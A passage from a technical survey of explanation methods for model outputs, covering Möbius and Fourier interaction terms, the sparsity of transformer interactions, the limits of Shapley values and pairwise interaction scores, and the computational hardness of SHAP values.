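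The choice of inputs also lowers the measured degree. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* selects ten meaningful words from each prompt and always keeps the rest. An AND of three selected words and five others then looks like a three-way AND, because the other five are always present. More generally, the Möbius coefficient measured for a set of selected words is the sum of the full-prompt coefficients for every set that combines those words with any number of the unselected words, including none. A prompt with much larger interactions can therefore still produce a short list of small sets.

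The study's main question was whether different models use the same terms. It compared pairs of models on the same next word, using 20 prompts from a collection of financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia. A term counts as shared if it is salient and has the same sign in both models. On average, pairs of models had between 2 and 22 shared terms and between 58 and 78 unshared terms. Shared terms tended to involve fewer words and have stronger effects.

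The ends of these ranges add up to 80 for both (2 + 78 and 22 + 58), which suggests that the comparison kept the 80 strongest terms of each model. If so, the total was chosen and doesn't measure sparsity. Two models that each picked 80 of the 2,046 possible terms at random, with random signs, would share about 1.6 terms on average, so sharing 2 is close to chance and sharing 22 is far above it.

The study also reports that shared terms account for 61 to 77 per cent of the prediction score among the more advanced models, including pairs from different companies. It describes this as more than two-thirds, which is true only of the upper part of the range. The percentage also depends on how much the other terms cancel one another. Suppose the shared terms add 2 to the score, and there are 60 other terms, 35 worth +0.1 and 25 worth −0.1. The other terms add only 1, so the shared percentage is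 67, although their absolute values add up to 6. On a masked prompt, some of those terms disappear and the rest may no longer cancel.

The study treats the non-shared terms as noise because they strongly cancel one another. That may be right for the intact prompt, but these terms still affect the masked outputs that a surrogate has to predict. The study also picks a next word to which both models assign high probability, which may increase the overlap. The results suggest that capable models share a few simple combinations, while most of their terms differ.

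None of these studies covers the leading models of 2026. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* tests models with up to about 14 billion parameters and leaves out larger and closed models because of the cost.

### When does theory predict few interactions?

Ren and colleagues argue that sparsity comes from the task and not from the network's architecture. If a task requires sensible answers for partly hidden inputs, they expect a well-trained network to have few interactions. We can state the three conditions of their sparsity proof more exactly with u(m), the average change in output when m of the n inputs are present, compared with a fully masked input:

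- No Möbius coefficient is non-zero on a set of more than M inputs.
- u(m) increases with m.
- For some positive p and all m′ < m, u(m′) is at least (m′/m)^p · u(m).

For example, when p = 1, the last condition requires half of the inputs to produce, on average, at least half of the full effect.

The conditions are sufficient for sparsity, in the theorem's sense, but not necessary. An output that is just the AND of two words has only one Möbius term, but it violates the last condition because u(1) is 0 and u(2) is positive. The proof therefore does not cover some of the simplest outputs.

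Large terms can also cancel in the averages and go undetected. Suppose each of 100 words adds 1 to the output, and every pair of words has a coefficient of +5 or −5, with equal numbers of each. The pair terms cancel in every average, so u(m) = m, and all three conditions hold with M = 2 and p = 1. Yet there are 4,950 pair terms, all larger in magnitude than the single-word terms. A bound on the number of terms therefore also depends on how much positive and negative coefficients cancel. This is a practical concern because the non-shared terms in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* cancel strongly.

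The condition on set size is an assumption about the trained network. Ren and colleagues support it with measurements on OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, in which interactions between many inputs were usually close to zero. They argue that an AND of 100 inputs would be too fragile to be useful, since hiding any one of them would switch it off. They acknowledge a few exceptions, but say that in those cases many large interactions can be summarised as one simple effect. This is true of an OR of many inputs, which is easy to describe even though its Möbius spectrum is dense.

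The condition that more inputs produce a higher score can fail when the text contains misleading evidence. In a small example, Llama did better on the trolley problem without the last sentence. The theorem needs the condition to hold only on average, but a long prompt with many distracting passages could violate that too. Language models also see few training texts in which half of the words are placeholders, so training doesn't directly reward smooth behaviour on such text.

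### Transformers and sensitive functions

Another theoretical argument does depend on architecture. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, study how strongly a transformer's output can depend on many input bits at once. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models. For a function f on strings of n bits, written as +1 and −1, their measure is the average sensitivity:

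as(f) = average over all strings x of Σ over i of (f(x) − f(x with bit i flipped))²/4

For a function with outputs +1 and −1, this is the sum of the influences of all the bits. As before, each squared Fourier coefficient counts as many times as its set has members:

as(f) = Σ over all T of |T| · F(T)²

Weight on large sets therefore makes a function sensitive. The average sensitivity of parity is n, and that of majority is of order √n, or about 8 for 100 bits. It is 1 for a function that returns the first bit, and 1/n for the mean of all bits.

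In a transformer, attention averages information from many positions. Without a step called layer normalisation, changing one bit changes the output at any other position by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. Layer normalisation rescales the activations and can amplify these small differences, so a transformer can in principle compute parity. But it also amplifies small errors in the parameters. Hahn and Rofin prove that the average squared amplification for parity must grow roughly as √n if the other parameters stay the same size.

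Their main theorem gives a lower bound on how much a sufficiently wide transformer's output changes when its parameters move a tiny amount in a random direction. For outputs between −1 and 1, the mean squared change on long inputs is at least as(f)/(2n), minus a correction that shrinks exponentially with the network's width. If the outputs are exactly +1 and −1, the bound is as(f)/n. For parity, the bound is therefore close to 1, on a scale where a complete flip from −1 to +1 is a squared change of 4. For majority, as(f)/n goes to zero as inputs get longer, so the theorem does not imply a similarly large change.

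Solutions for parity are therefore isolated points in parameter space, and training is unlikely to find them or keep them as inputs get longer. Consistent with this, Hahn and Rofin found that when they trained transformers on longer inputs, solutions for parity became more fragile, while those for majority hardly changed. Transformers do learn parities of a few bits well, so the bias doesn't prevent them from learning double negatives and other small XORs.

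*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) reviews later work, including a study of functions with more than two outputs, which found that lower sensitivity was associated with better robustness and less fragile solutions. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves a related bias for transformers with random parameters. On sufficiently long inputs, almost every such transformer has some string for which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. The bias persisted after training in the paper's experiments.

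The 2026 paper predicts that even the function that returns the first bit is effectively unlearnable, because flipping that bit changes the output on every string. But Hahn and Rofin count it among the functions that transformers learn well. The two claims may differ because of input length. Hahn and Rofin note that transformers can represent such functions if their attention gets sharper as inputs get longer, while the 2026 result concerns fixed parameters and sufficiently long inputs.

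Low average sensitivity matters for explanations because it limits the Fourier weight on large sets of inputs. If as(f) = A, the squared Fourier coefficients on sets of k or more inputs sum to at most A/k. But this bound can be weak. For the majority function on 100 bits, it guarantees only that at most 10 per cent of the weight lies on sets of 80 or more inputs.

Low sensitivity also doesn't imply Fourier sparsity, since an AND of all n inputs has almost no sensitivity on average.

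These theorems are also about data bits, not masks. In a value function, each position switches between a particular word and its placeholder rather than between two fixed symbols. A bias against functions that are sensitive to every symbol makes it plausible that value functions have low degree too, but doesn't prove it.

### Counting, parity and arithmetic

Some tasks should produce high-degree outputs if the model does them correctly. Suppose a passage names twelve guests and the question asks how many came. If f is the number the model gives, each name adds 1 and f has degree one. But the usual value function for generated text scores the original answer, "twelve". A model that counts correctly gives this answer only if all twelve names are present, so a score of 1 for "twelve" and 0 otherwise is an AND of twelve variables, which has degree twelve.

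If the question is whether the number of guests is even, the score depends on a twelve-way parity. A surrogate limited to terms of at most five inputs visibly fails on the parity. But it can miss the wide AND and still have a high R² when ordinary word effects are also present, so high degree is easier to overlook in counting than in parity.

Whether a real model has such terms depends on how it reaches its answer. Given the bias against long parities, a language model that answers in one step may well guess from a few cues. Its value function would then have a lower degree than the task requires, and a good low-degree surrogate would be a sign that the model isn't doing the task.

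Arithmetic can have high degree without high sensitivity. When we add two binary numbers with random digits, the carry out of the highest position can depend on every digit, so its degree grows with the length of the numbers. But flipping either of the two highest digits changes the carry with probability 1/2, flipping either of the next two changes it with probability 1/4, and so on. The average sensitivity is therefore below 2, and most of the Fourier weight lies on small sets. By contrast, the sum modulo 2 of a long list of numbers is the parity of their last digits, so flipping any one of those digits changes the result.

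The DROP results don't show a clear effect of arithmetic. With 32–63 inputs, SPEX reached an R² of 0.58 on DROP and 0.57 on HotpotQA, which mainly requires combining facts. On sentiment it reached 0.93. Whether the model generates an answer or classifies a review seems to matter more, although the models and the kinds of input differ too. A cleaner test would keep the model and text fixed and vary only whether the answer is a count, a parity or a single fact.

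Such a test is harder to run on models that write out their reasoning. Hahn and Rofin find that the fragility of parity disappears when a transformer has a scratchpad, because the transformer can then update the parity one bit at a time. A reasoning model could therefore produce a high-degree output that it would be unlikely to compute in one step. To measure this, the model would have to write new reasoning for every mask. If the value function instead keeps the original reasoning and scores the original answer, the model can read the result from that reasoning, and masking the prompt may have little effect.

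## What do Shapley values and interaction scores leave out?

Most explanations in use don't list terms at all. They give each input a single number, usually its Shapley value. To define it, suppose we start from the fully masked text and restore the inputs one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of an input is the average change in the output at the moment we restore it. The Banzhaf value, introduced earlier, averages over uniformly random masks of the other inputs instead. As a formula, the Shapley value is

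φ_i = Σ over all S ⊆ [n] without i of |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · (f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S))

where the fraction is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before input i.

Both values are short sums in the Möbius basis. An AND term on a set T switches on when the last of its inputs arrives. In a random order, input i is the last of T with probability 1/|T|. In a random mask, the other inputs of T are all present with probability 1/2^(|T|−1). This gives the formulas that Kang and colleagues state in *Learning to Understand*:

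Shapley(i) = Σ over all T containing i of a(T)/|T|

Banzhaf(i) = Σ over all T containing i of a(T)/2^(|T|−1)

The Fourier forms are

Banzhaf(i) = −2 · F({i})

Shapley(i) = −2 · Σ over all T containing i with |T| odd of F(T)/|T|

Kang and colleagues derive both formulas in an appendix to *SPEX*, but the paper's summary table omits the factor −2 from the Shapley formula.

A shorter derivation uses the four axioms that uniquely determine the Shapley value. The values add up to f([n]) − f(∅) (efficiency), interchangeable inputs get equal values (symmetry), an input that never changes the output gets zero (dummy), and the values for a sum of functions are the sums of the values (linearity). By linearity, we only need the Shapley values of a single parity χ_T. Inputs outside T get zero by the dummy axiom, and inputs in T share the total equally by symmetry. The total is χ_T([n]) − χ_T(∅) = (−1)^|T|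 − 1, so each input in T gets 0 if |T| is even and −2/|T| if |T| is odd. Multiplying these values by F(T) and adding over all T gives the formula.

### Terms of even size drop out

In the two-word film example, the Shapley values are 4 and 2. The pair's Fourier coefficient of 3 does not affect them, although it accounts for 9/14 of the variance. If we change that coefficient to −3, the Shapley values stay the same, but the output becomes −5 with neither word, 5 with "never" alone, 3 with "fails" alone and 1 with both. Each word now raises the score by itself, and adding the second word lowers it, which is the reverse of a double negative.

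Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explain this in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* by splitting f into an odd and an even part. The odd part is (f(S) − f([n] \ S))/2, half the difference between f's values on a mask and on its complement. Swapping kept and removed inputs flips the sign of parity functions on odd-sized sets and leaves those on even-sized sets unchanged. The Shapley value depends only on the odd part.

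AND and OR have the same odd part, because the OR of a mask equals 1 minus the AND of its complement. Their Fourier coefficients on odd-sized sets are all −1/2^d, so the two functions have the same Shapley values and the same Banzhaf values. For XOR, the odd part depends on whether d is even or odd.

| d | AND or OR: Shapley | AND or OR: Banzhaf | XOR: Shapley | XOR: Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
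| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1/512 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1/11 | 1/1,024 | 1/11 | 0 |

Each of ten sentences has a Shapley value of 1/10 both when an answer needs all ten and when any one is enough, although removing one sentence destroys the answer in the first case and changes nothing in the second. Both inputs of a two-way XOR have a value of 0, although switching either one always flips the output. In a three-way XOR, each input has a value of 1/3, the same as in a three-way AND, a three-way OR or a plain average of three inputs. In the earlier passage of nine sentences, where any of three groups was enough for the right answer, every sentence has a value of 1/9, so the values don't show how the sentences are grouped.

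These ties hold when f is an AND, OR or XOR of the mask bits, but a removal rule that averages over random bits can break them. Under such a rule, for the patient with all three symptoms, each symptom has a Shapley value of 7/24 if the model is an AND and 1/24 if it is an OR.

Shapley values leave out the even part of the spectrum, which also helps in estimating them. Programs that estimate Shapley values often run each sampled mask together with its complement, which lowers the error. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that this pairing separates the odd part of the function from the even part, so the even part no longer affects the estimate. On paired masks, a fit with only single-input terms gives the same Shapley values as one that also includes a term for every pair of inputs. Their estimator, OddSHAP, uses ProxySPEX to select the important Fourier terms of odd size and fits only those.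 In tests on eight datasets, with about 100 queries per input, OddSHAP had the lowest average error on the four with 60 or more inputs, but some other method did better on each of the four smaller ones.

### What interaction scores do with larger terms

Interaction scores extend the list to pairs, triples and so on, up to a maximum size called the order. Most of them start from the mixed difference

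f(S ∪ {i, j}) − f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S ∪ {j}) + f(S)

which measures how much restoring input i changes the effect of input j. They differ mainly in how they treat terms on larger sets.

- The Banzhaf interaction index averages the mixed difference over all masks of the other inputs. The result is (−2)^|T| · F(T), a single rescaled Fourier coefficient, which is 4 · F({i, j}) for a pair.
- The Shapley interaction index uses a weighted average. For a pair, it is 4 times the sum of F(T)/(|T| − 1) over the even-sized sets T that contain both inputs. Here the odd-sized terms drop out.
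- Faith-Banzhaf deletes every Fourier term above the chosen order and rewrites the rest as ANDs. By Parseval's identity, no other surrogate of that order has a higher R².
- Shapley–Taylor keeps the Möbius coefficients below the maximum order as they are. It divides each larger coefficient equally among the subsets of the maximum size.
- Faith-Shap is a weighted least-squares fit, described below. Kim and Lee give its closed form, which is the Möbius coefficient plus a correction from all sets above the maximum order. With three inputs and order two, the correction adds half of the triple's coefficient to each pair and subtracts a sixth of it from each single input.

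The table shows these rules applied at order two to the AND, OR and XOR of three inputs. The first row gives the exact Möbius coefficients for comparison. It omits the coefficient of the triple, which is 1 for AND, 1 for OR and 4 for XOR.

| Score | AND: single | AND: pair | OR: single | OR: pair | XOR: single | XOR: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
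| Banzhaf interaction | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | −1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | −1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1 | −2/3 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 5/6 | −1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |

Pair scores separate AND from OR, which have opposite signs in every row below the first, but XOR is still a problem. Its Shapley–Taylor list is identical to that of OR. Its Shapley interaction and Faith-Shap lists are the same as those of a plain average of three inputs, which has no interaction. Both Banzhaf-type scores are all zeros for XOR.

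The scores can be misleading even for the AND of three sentences. One or two of the sentences without the rest have no effect on the answer, but Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap give each sentence a negative individual score, which a reader would naturally take to mean that it counts against the answer when it appears alone. The negative scores only offset the positive pair scores, which approximate a three-way interaction that a list limited to pairs can't include.

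At order three, Faith-Banzhaf, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap all reproduce the Möbius coefficients of these functions exactly, but four-way terms then cause the same kind of problem. With 20 inputs, an order-two list has at most 211 numbers, including a constant, while the function has more than a million independent values. Very different functions must therefore share the same list unless we know that the degree is low.

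### The sign of a pair score

*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the usual reading of the Shapley interaction index, in which a positive score means that two inputs complement each other and a negative score means that they are redundant. In *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues read their terms the same way. They had a vision-language model describe a photograph of a dog playing with a basketball, and blurred the cells of a 6 × 8 grid to measure each cell's effect on that description. Cells with the dog and cells with the ball had positive joint terms, while different parts of the dog had negative ones, which they took as a sign of redundancy.

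A negative score can also have another cause. Oh (2026) points out in *How do features act in an individual prediction?* that an OR with both inputs active and an AND with one input inactive have the same pairwise Shapley interaction. Suppose the inputs are two symptoms and we replace masked bits with random ones. For a patient with both symptoms, the OR averages 3/4 when both bits are masked and equals 1 otherwise, so the pair score is 1 − 1 − 1 + 3/4 = −1/4. For a patient with only the first symptom, the AND averages 1/4 when both bits are masked, 1/2 when only the first is kept, and 0 whenever the second is kept, so the pair score is 0 − 1/2 − 0 + 1/4 = −1/4. The first symptom's Shapley value is 1/8 in both cases. These scores therefore don't distinguish an OR where either symptom would be enough on its own from an AND where the absence of the second symptom prevents the first from having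 any effect.

Oh's remedy is to label each feature using three measurements: the feature's effect on its own, its effect when everything else is in place, and the effect of everything else without it. The six labels are inactive, standalone, amplified, redundant, gated and reversed. In both models in the example, the first symptom has an effect of 1/4 on its own and none when everything else is in place. The second symptom alone raises the OR by 1/4 and lowers the AND by 1/4, so the first symptom is labeled "redundant" for the OR and "gated" for the AND.

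On synthetic functions with known logic, interaction values alone never distinguished substitution from gating, while the labels did so correctly about three-quarters of the time. Applying the same rules to Shapley interaction values, together with the attribution of the remaining features, worked about as well. So Shapley-type scores contain the information, but only in combination. On eight real tabular datasets, Oh found that 45 to 57 per cent of feature pairs with nearly identical Shapley values had different labels. That share depends on the minimum effect size that the user chooses to count as relevant.

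The labels can also fail on XOR. When all three inputs of a three-way XOR are 1 and the baseline is fixed at 0, each input raises the output by 1 both alone and in context, so its label would be "standalone", as in a sum. Oh's method instead averages over rows of background data. If those rows are uniformly random bits, each input has no effect alone but raises the output by 1/2 in context, so its label is "amplified".

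### A theorem about pair scores

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, from June 2026, argues more generally that one signed number per pair cannot simultaneously represent what a feature contributes uniquely, what it shares with others and what arises only in combination.

The theorem covers only one function, the XOR of three independent fair bits. It assumes squared loss, a model that computes the XOR perfectly, and a removal rule that replaces missing bits with uniform random ones. Under this rule, all pairwise Möbius coefficients are zero, and the triple's coefficient is +1/2 or −1/2, depending on the input. By the theorem, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap give every pair a score of zero, while the Shapley interaction index gives each pair +1/4 or −1/4.

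The zeros hold only if the maximum order is at least three. At order two, the formulas above give ±1/6 for Shapley–Taylor and ±1/4 for Faith-Shap. At order three, both scores correctly give the triple ±1/2, so a reader misses the effect only by looking at the pairs and ignoring the triple. The paper acknowledges that the theorem describes an exact failure on one minimal function and is not a universal impossibility result. Its broader claim about all scalar scores repeats the counting argument that a short list can't hold everything.

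The proposed replacement, Stochastic Hi-Fi, gives each feature three numbers. A feature's gain is the drop in expected loss when we add it to a given set of kept features. Uniqueness U is the smallest gain over all such sets. Redundancy R is the gain from adding the feature to the empty set, minus U. Synergy S is the largest gain minus the gain on the empty set. The table gives U, R and S for each symptom of the patient who has all three symptoms, under two removal rules.

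| Model | Random bits: U, R, S | Fixed baseline 0: U, R, S |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/8, 0, 3/8 | 0, 0, 1 |
| OR | 0, 1/8, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| XOR | 0, 0, 1/2 | −1, 2, 0 |

With random bits, the three profiles differ sensibly. But with a fixed baseline, the XOR, the paper's standard example of synergy, has a synergy of 0 and a redundancy of 2. The paper found only modest changes between two kinds of random background, but a fixed token, the usual choice for text, is a much larger change. The method also needs the smallest and largest gains over 2^(n−1) sets, so sampling those sets tends to overestimate uniqueness.

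In the first test, small neural networks learned functions built from XORs. On a dataset with third-order structure, the estimated uniqueness and pairwise synergy had correlations of 0.98 and 0.91 with the true values. The paper reports that its method recovered up to 411 times more signal than pair scores on the three-way XOR. Its theorem implies a ratio of 2 for the Shapley interaction index (1/2 versus 1/4). The larger figure may come from averaging over many inputs, where scores of +1/4 and −1/4 cancel.

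The second test used 880 chest X-rays on which doctors had marked the disease. Stochastic Hi-Fi located the marked area about as well as GradCAM, an established method, but a simple gradient map did clearly better than both (0.43 against 0.29 and 0.27). When the researchers deleted the regions each method ranked highest, the model's score fell fastest with Stochastic Hi-Fi (0.269 against 0.332 for GradCAM, where lower is better). But GradCAM did worse on this measure than a random map (0.309), so beating it is only weak evidence for Stochastic Hi-Fi.

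The third and most persuasive test covered all 1,024 combinations of ten attention heads in GPT-2 small, on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right one of two names. Switching off head 4.11 alone changed the result by only 0.02, but its synergy was 0.46. Some types of head mostly reinforced each other, while others mostly duplicated each other. Experiments that switch off one head at a time, which are common in research on model internals, would not have revealed either pattern.

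### Dividing a total

Shapley values also do badly on R². In *SPEX*, a surrogate that adds up the Shapley values of single words had an R² of 0.62 on the shortest film reviews and −17.31 on the longest. With Banzhaf values, R² was 0.84 and 0.59. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang and colleagues found that short lists of Möbius coefficients were up to twice as faithful as Shapley or Banzhaf values with the same number of terms.

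Sampling error may explain part of the gap for long reviews, because the experimenters could only estimate the values. But even a surrogate built from exact Shapley values can have a negative R². For a three-way AND, this surrogate adds 1/3 for each sentence kept, so it predicts 2/3 when two sentences are present and the model returns 0. Its R² over all eight masks is −0.90. A surrogate that uses Banzhaf values and a suitable constant reaches 0.43, the highest R² possible without interactions. On the intact passage, however, the Shapley surrogate matches the model's output of 1, while the Banzhaf surrogate returns 0.5.

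The two surrogates are best fits to different targets. Banzhaf values come from an ordinary least-squares fit over all masks. Shapley values come from a fit that must match the model exactly on the empty and full masks and gives every other mask S a weight of

1/(|S| · (n − |S|) · C(n, |S|))

where C(n, |S|) is the number of masks that keep as many inputs as S does. With 100 inputs, the masks that keep or remove just one input have about a fifth of the total weight, although there are only 200 of them among 2^100. R² on uniformly random masks tests the fit almost entirely on masks that count for very little.

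Faith-Shap uses the same constrained fit but allows larger terms, so "faithful" here means only that it fits well under those weights. On HotpotQA passages of 8–15 sentences, its order-two version had an R² of −19.14, compared with 0.63 for Faith-Banzhaf.

The defence of the Shapley value is that it was never meant to reconstruct the function. Kang and colleagues call the low R² unsurprising because Shapley values are designed to add up to the unmasked output, not to be faithful. The values divide credit for the inputs' joint output among the individual inputs. For that purpose, the ties between AND, OR and XOR are correct. Three interchangeable inputs that jointly produce 1 should each receive 1/3, whatever the mechanism. A two-way XOR produces the same output with both inputs as with neither, so there is no credit to divide.

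This is a good reason to use Shapley values for paying the owners of training data. If three owners supply data, equal payment seems fair both when the model needs all three sets and when the sets are copies of one another. But a buyer can't tell from the payments whether one owner could be dropped, because they are the same in both cases, even though dropping one would ruin the model in the first case and have no effect in the second.

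## When is an exact explanation too costly to compute?

So far, the main obstacle has been the number of model runs. But computing an exact explanation can be infeasible even when we have the model's full description, such as a formula, a decision tree or a list of weights, and don't need to query it. With 100 inputs, the Shapley formula sums over about 6 · 10^29 masks for each input, so an exact method needs a shortcut.

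For some models, there is probably no fast way to compute an exact explanation, where "fast" means in time polynomial in the size of the input. This is because the problem is #P-hard for those models, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would also give a fast way to count the solutions of any problem whose individual solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any #P-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists.

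### SHAP values and the average output

SHAP values are Shapley values that handle removed features by averaging the model's output over their possible values. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that if the features are independent, computing SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's average output, up to a polynomial factor.

The SHAP values for an input add up to the model's output on that input minus its average output, so subtracting their sum from that output gives the average.

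For the other direction, note that the Shapley weights depend only on how many inputs a mask keeps. We therefore don't need every f(S), only the total v_k of f(S) over all masks that keep k inputs. Take a patient with every symptom, and let p be the probability that a redrawn symptom is present. If we keep each symptom with probability z/(1 + z) and redraw it otherwise, it is present with probability (p + z)/(1 + z), still independently of the others. The model's average output under these new probabilities, E_z, is therefore an average of the value function over random masks:

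v_0 + v_1 · z + … + v_n · z^n = (1 + z)^n · E_z

Computing E_z for n + 1 different values of z gives n + 1 linear equations, which we can solve for the totals. For an AND of two symptoms with p = 1/2, the totals are 1/4, 1 and 1. At z = 1, each symptom is present with probability 3/4, so E_z is 9/16, and 4 · 9/16 = 9/4, which is the sum of the totals. To get one feature's SHAP value, we find the totals over the other features twice, once with that feature present and once with it absent. For 100 features, computing all the SHAP values this way takes about 20,000 average outputs instead of a sum over all masks.

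The average output of a decision tree is easy to compute by weighting each leaf's value by the probability of reaching it. Averages are also easy to compute for linear regressions and sums of trees. For a DNF (an OR of ANDs) or a CNF (an AND of ORs), the average over uniformly random inputs is the share of inputs that make the formula true, so computing it exactly means counting those inputs. This is #P-hard even for a DNF in which every AND has two inputs and none is negated. The difficulty comes from ANDs that share inputs, since the count is easy when they share none.

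SHAP values for the probability output of a logistic regression are #P-hard to compute, even though those for its logit are trivial because the logit is a sum of single-feature effects. The proof relies on the hardness of counting the ways to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. With very large weights, the logistic curve is almost a step, so the average output is nearly the share of inputs whose weighted sum exceeds a threshold. Comparing the shares at two nearby thresholds gives the number of inputs whose weighted sum equals a particular value. The hardness result extends to neural networks with logistic units, since a single unit is already a logistic regression.

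These hard cases need weights with many digits. If 100 weights lie between −5 and 5 and have two decimal places, there are only about 100,000 possible sums, and a table of their probabilities gives the exact average in roughly ten million steps. The theorem also doesn't rule out good approximations. Averaging a feature's effect over 10,000 random orders of the features estimates its SHAP value with a standard error of at most 0.01 when outputs lie between 0 and 1.

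Dependent features make exact computation even harder. Van den Broeck and colleagues consider a rule that draws the removed features from their distribution given the kept ones. Suppose all features depend on one common variable but are otherwise independent, and the model returns that variable. Each kept feature is evidence about the common variable, so computing the model's SHAP values is already NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. If the distribution is a table of data, the problem is #P-hard, even though computing the average output takes only one pass through the table. TreeSHAP therefore can't be modified to compute these conditional values exactly in polynomial time, unless the counting problems in #P can also be solved in polynomial time. The usual workaround is to draw the removed features independently of the kept ones, which can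 produce unrealistic combinations.

### From a Fourier list to SHAP values

The average output is easy to compute when a function has few Fourier terms. If the features are independent and feature i equals 1 with probability p_i, the average parity of a set T is the product of (1 − 2p_i) over T. Computing the average output of a function with k terms therefore takes k such products. If all the p_i are 1/2, the average is the constant term.

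*SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation* (Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, 2024) introduces FourierSHAP, a two-stage method that uses this property. The first stage writes the whole model as a short sum of parities of the data bits, with coefficients ĝ(T). The second stage computes SHAP values from that sum. FourierSHAP reuses the same sum for all inputs to the model, while SPEX needs a new one for every output it explains.

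Its removal rule replaces the removed features with those of a row of background data and averages over the rows. Take one row x, and let T′ be the features in T on which x differs from the input we are explaining. Restoring a feature in T′ flips the sign of the parity, and restoring any other feature leaves it unchanged. As a function of the mask, the parity of T is therefore χ_T(x) times the parity of T′. By the Shapley formula for a single parity, each feature in T′ receives

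−2 · ĝ(T) · χ_T(x) / |T′| if |T′| is odd, and 0 if |T′| is even.

We then sum this over the terms and average over the rows. The paper reaches the same result through a longer counting argument. It scales its coefficients by √(2^n) but omits this factor from the final formula. With ĝ(T) as defined here, the factor is unnecessary.

For example, suppose the model is the XOR of three symptoms, the patient has all three, and the background has two rows, 000 and 011. The only non-constant Fourier coefficient is −1/2, on all three symptoms. The first row differs from the patient in every symptom, so each symptom gets an attribution of 1/3. The second row differs only in the first symptom, which gets 1. Averaged over the two rows, the first symptom gets 2/3 and the others get 1/6 each. These add up to 1, the difference between the model's output for the patient, which is 1, and its output for both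 rows, which is 0.

The number of steps is proportional to features times rows times terms. With 20 features, 100 rows and 1,000 terms, that is about two million simple steps, compared with the 105 million model runs calculated earlier for averaging on every mask.

### How accurate and fast is this?

The first stage can be exact for trees. For a black-box model, it uses a sparse Fourier algorithm whose number of queries is proportional to n · k for k terms. Even if the model isn't sparse, the squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible with k terms.

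The error in the list of Fourier terms carries over to the SHAP values. *SHAP values through General Fourier Representations* (2025) bounds the SHAP error in terms of the mean square of the part of the model that the list leaves out. If the features are independent and uniformly random, a missing term on a feature set T changes the SHAP value of each feature in T by ±ĝ(T)/|T|. The mean squared SHAP error over random inputs is therefore no larger than the mean squared error of the list.

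The error for an individual input can be much larger than the root-mean-square error. If we approximate an AND of ten symptoms by its constant term, the root-mean-square error is only 0.03. But for a patient with all ten symptoms, each SHAP value should be 0.1, and the approximation gives 0.

Gorji and colleagues tested FourierSHAP on three protein datasets with 13, 80 and 236 binary features and on a dataset of graphics-processor settings with 40. The black-box models were small neural networks for two of the datasets and tree ensembles for the others. Once FourierSHAP had its list, it was 10 to 10,000 times faster than LinRegSHAP, a sampling method. On the neural networks, it was also more accurate than DeepLIFT, which has access to the network's internals, and 10 to 100 times faster. It was more accurate than FastSHAP, which trains a second network to predict SHAP values, in three of the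 four settings.

Since the first stage runs only once, these speed-ups matter most when there are many predictions to explain. The tests also favour the method, because tree ensembles have exactly sparse spectra. The accuracy of the first stage is an R² over random bit strings, which are rarely valid inputs for some of the datasets. In the 80-feature protein dataset, 20 bits encode the amino acid at each of four sites, and exactly one of the 20 should be 1. Fewer than one random string in 10^18 satisfies this. The comparison of final SHAP values is more informative because its reference is a long run of KernelSHAP, a sampling method.

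With full access to the trees, FourierSHAP was roughly ten or more times faster than TreeSHAP on the 13-feature and 40-feature datasets. On the other two datasets, its speed advantage shrank as the trees grew deeper. By the earlier bound, 20 trees have at most 440 Fourier terms at depth three but up to 436,920 at depth eight. The experiments also dropped small coefficients, so the results were approximate, matching TreeSHAP with an R² of at least 0.99.

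Other methods use the same shortcut. *SHAP zero Explains Biological Sequence Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost* computes a Fourier sketch of a model once and reuses it to explain predictions about guide RNA and DNA repair. When OddSHAP, by Fumagalli and colleagues, has too few queries for its regression, it returns the exact Shapley values of the fitted trees, since these are easy to compute for trees.

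### Sufficient subsets

Another kind of explanation is a set of features whose values determine the output. A set K is sufficient for a given input if keeping the features in K at their current values guarantees the same output, whatever values the other features take. The usual aim is to find the smallest such set.

When a model computes an AND of d symptoms, the explanation for a patient who has all of them must include all d, because changing any one switches the output off. For a patient who lacks a symptom, that absence alone is enough. For an OR, one present symptom is enough, but the explanation for a patient with no symptoms must include all d absences. For an XOR, the explanation must always include every input, because changing any one of them changes the output.

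| Function | Input | Smallest sufficient set | Fourier terms | Möbius terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | all present | d | 2^d | 1 |
| AND | at least one absent | 1 | 2^d | 1 |
| OR | at least one present | 1 | 2^d | 2^d − 1 |
| OR | all absent | d | 2^d | 2^d − 1 |
| XOR | any | d | 2 | 2^d − 1 |

With outputs of +1 and −1, the XOR of n variables has a single Fourier term, yet its smallest sufficient set always contains all n variables. The AND of ten variables has 1,024 Fourier terms, but its smallest sufficient set contains 1.01 variables on average over random inputs. Unlike the number of terms, the size of the smallest sufficient set depends on the input as well as the function.

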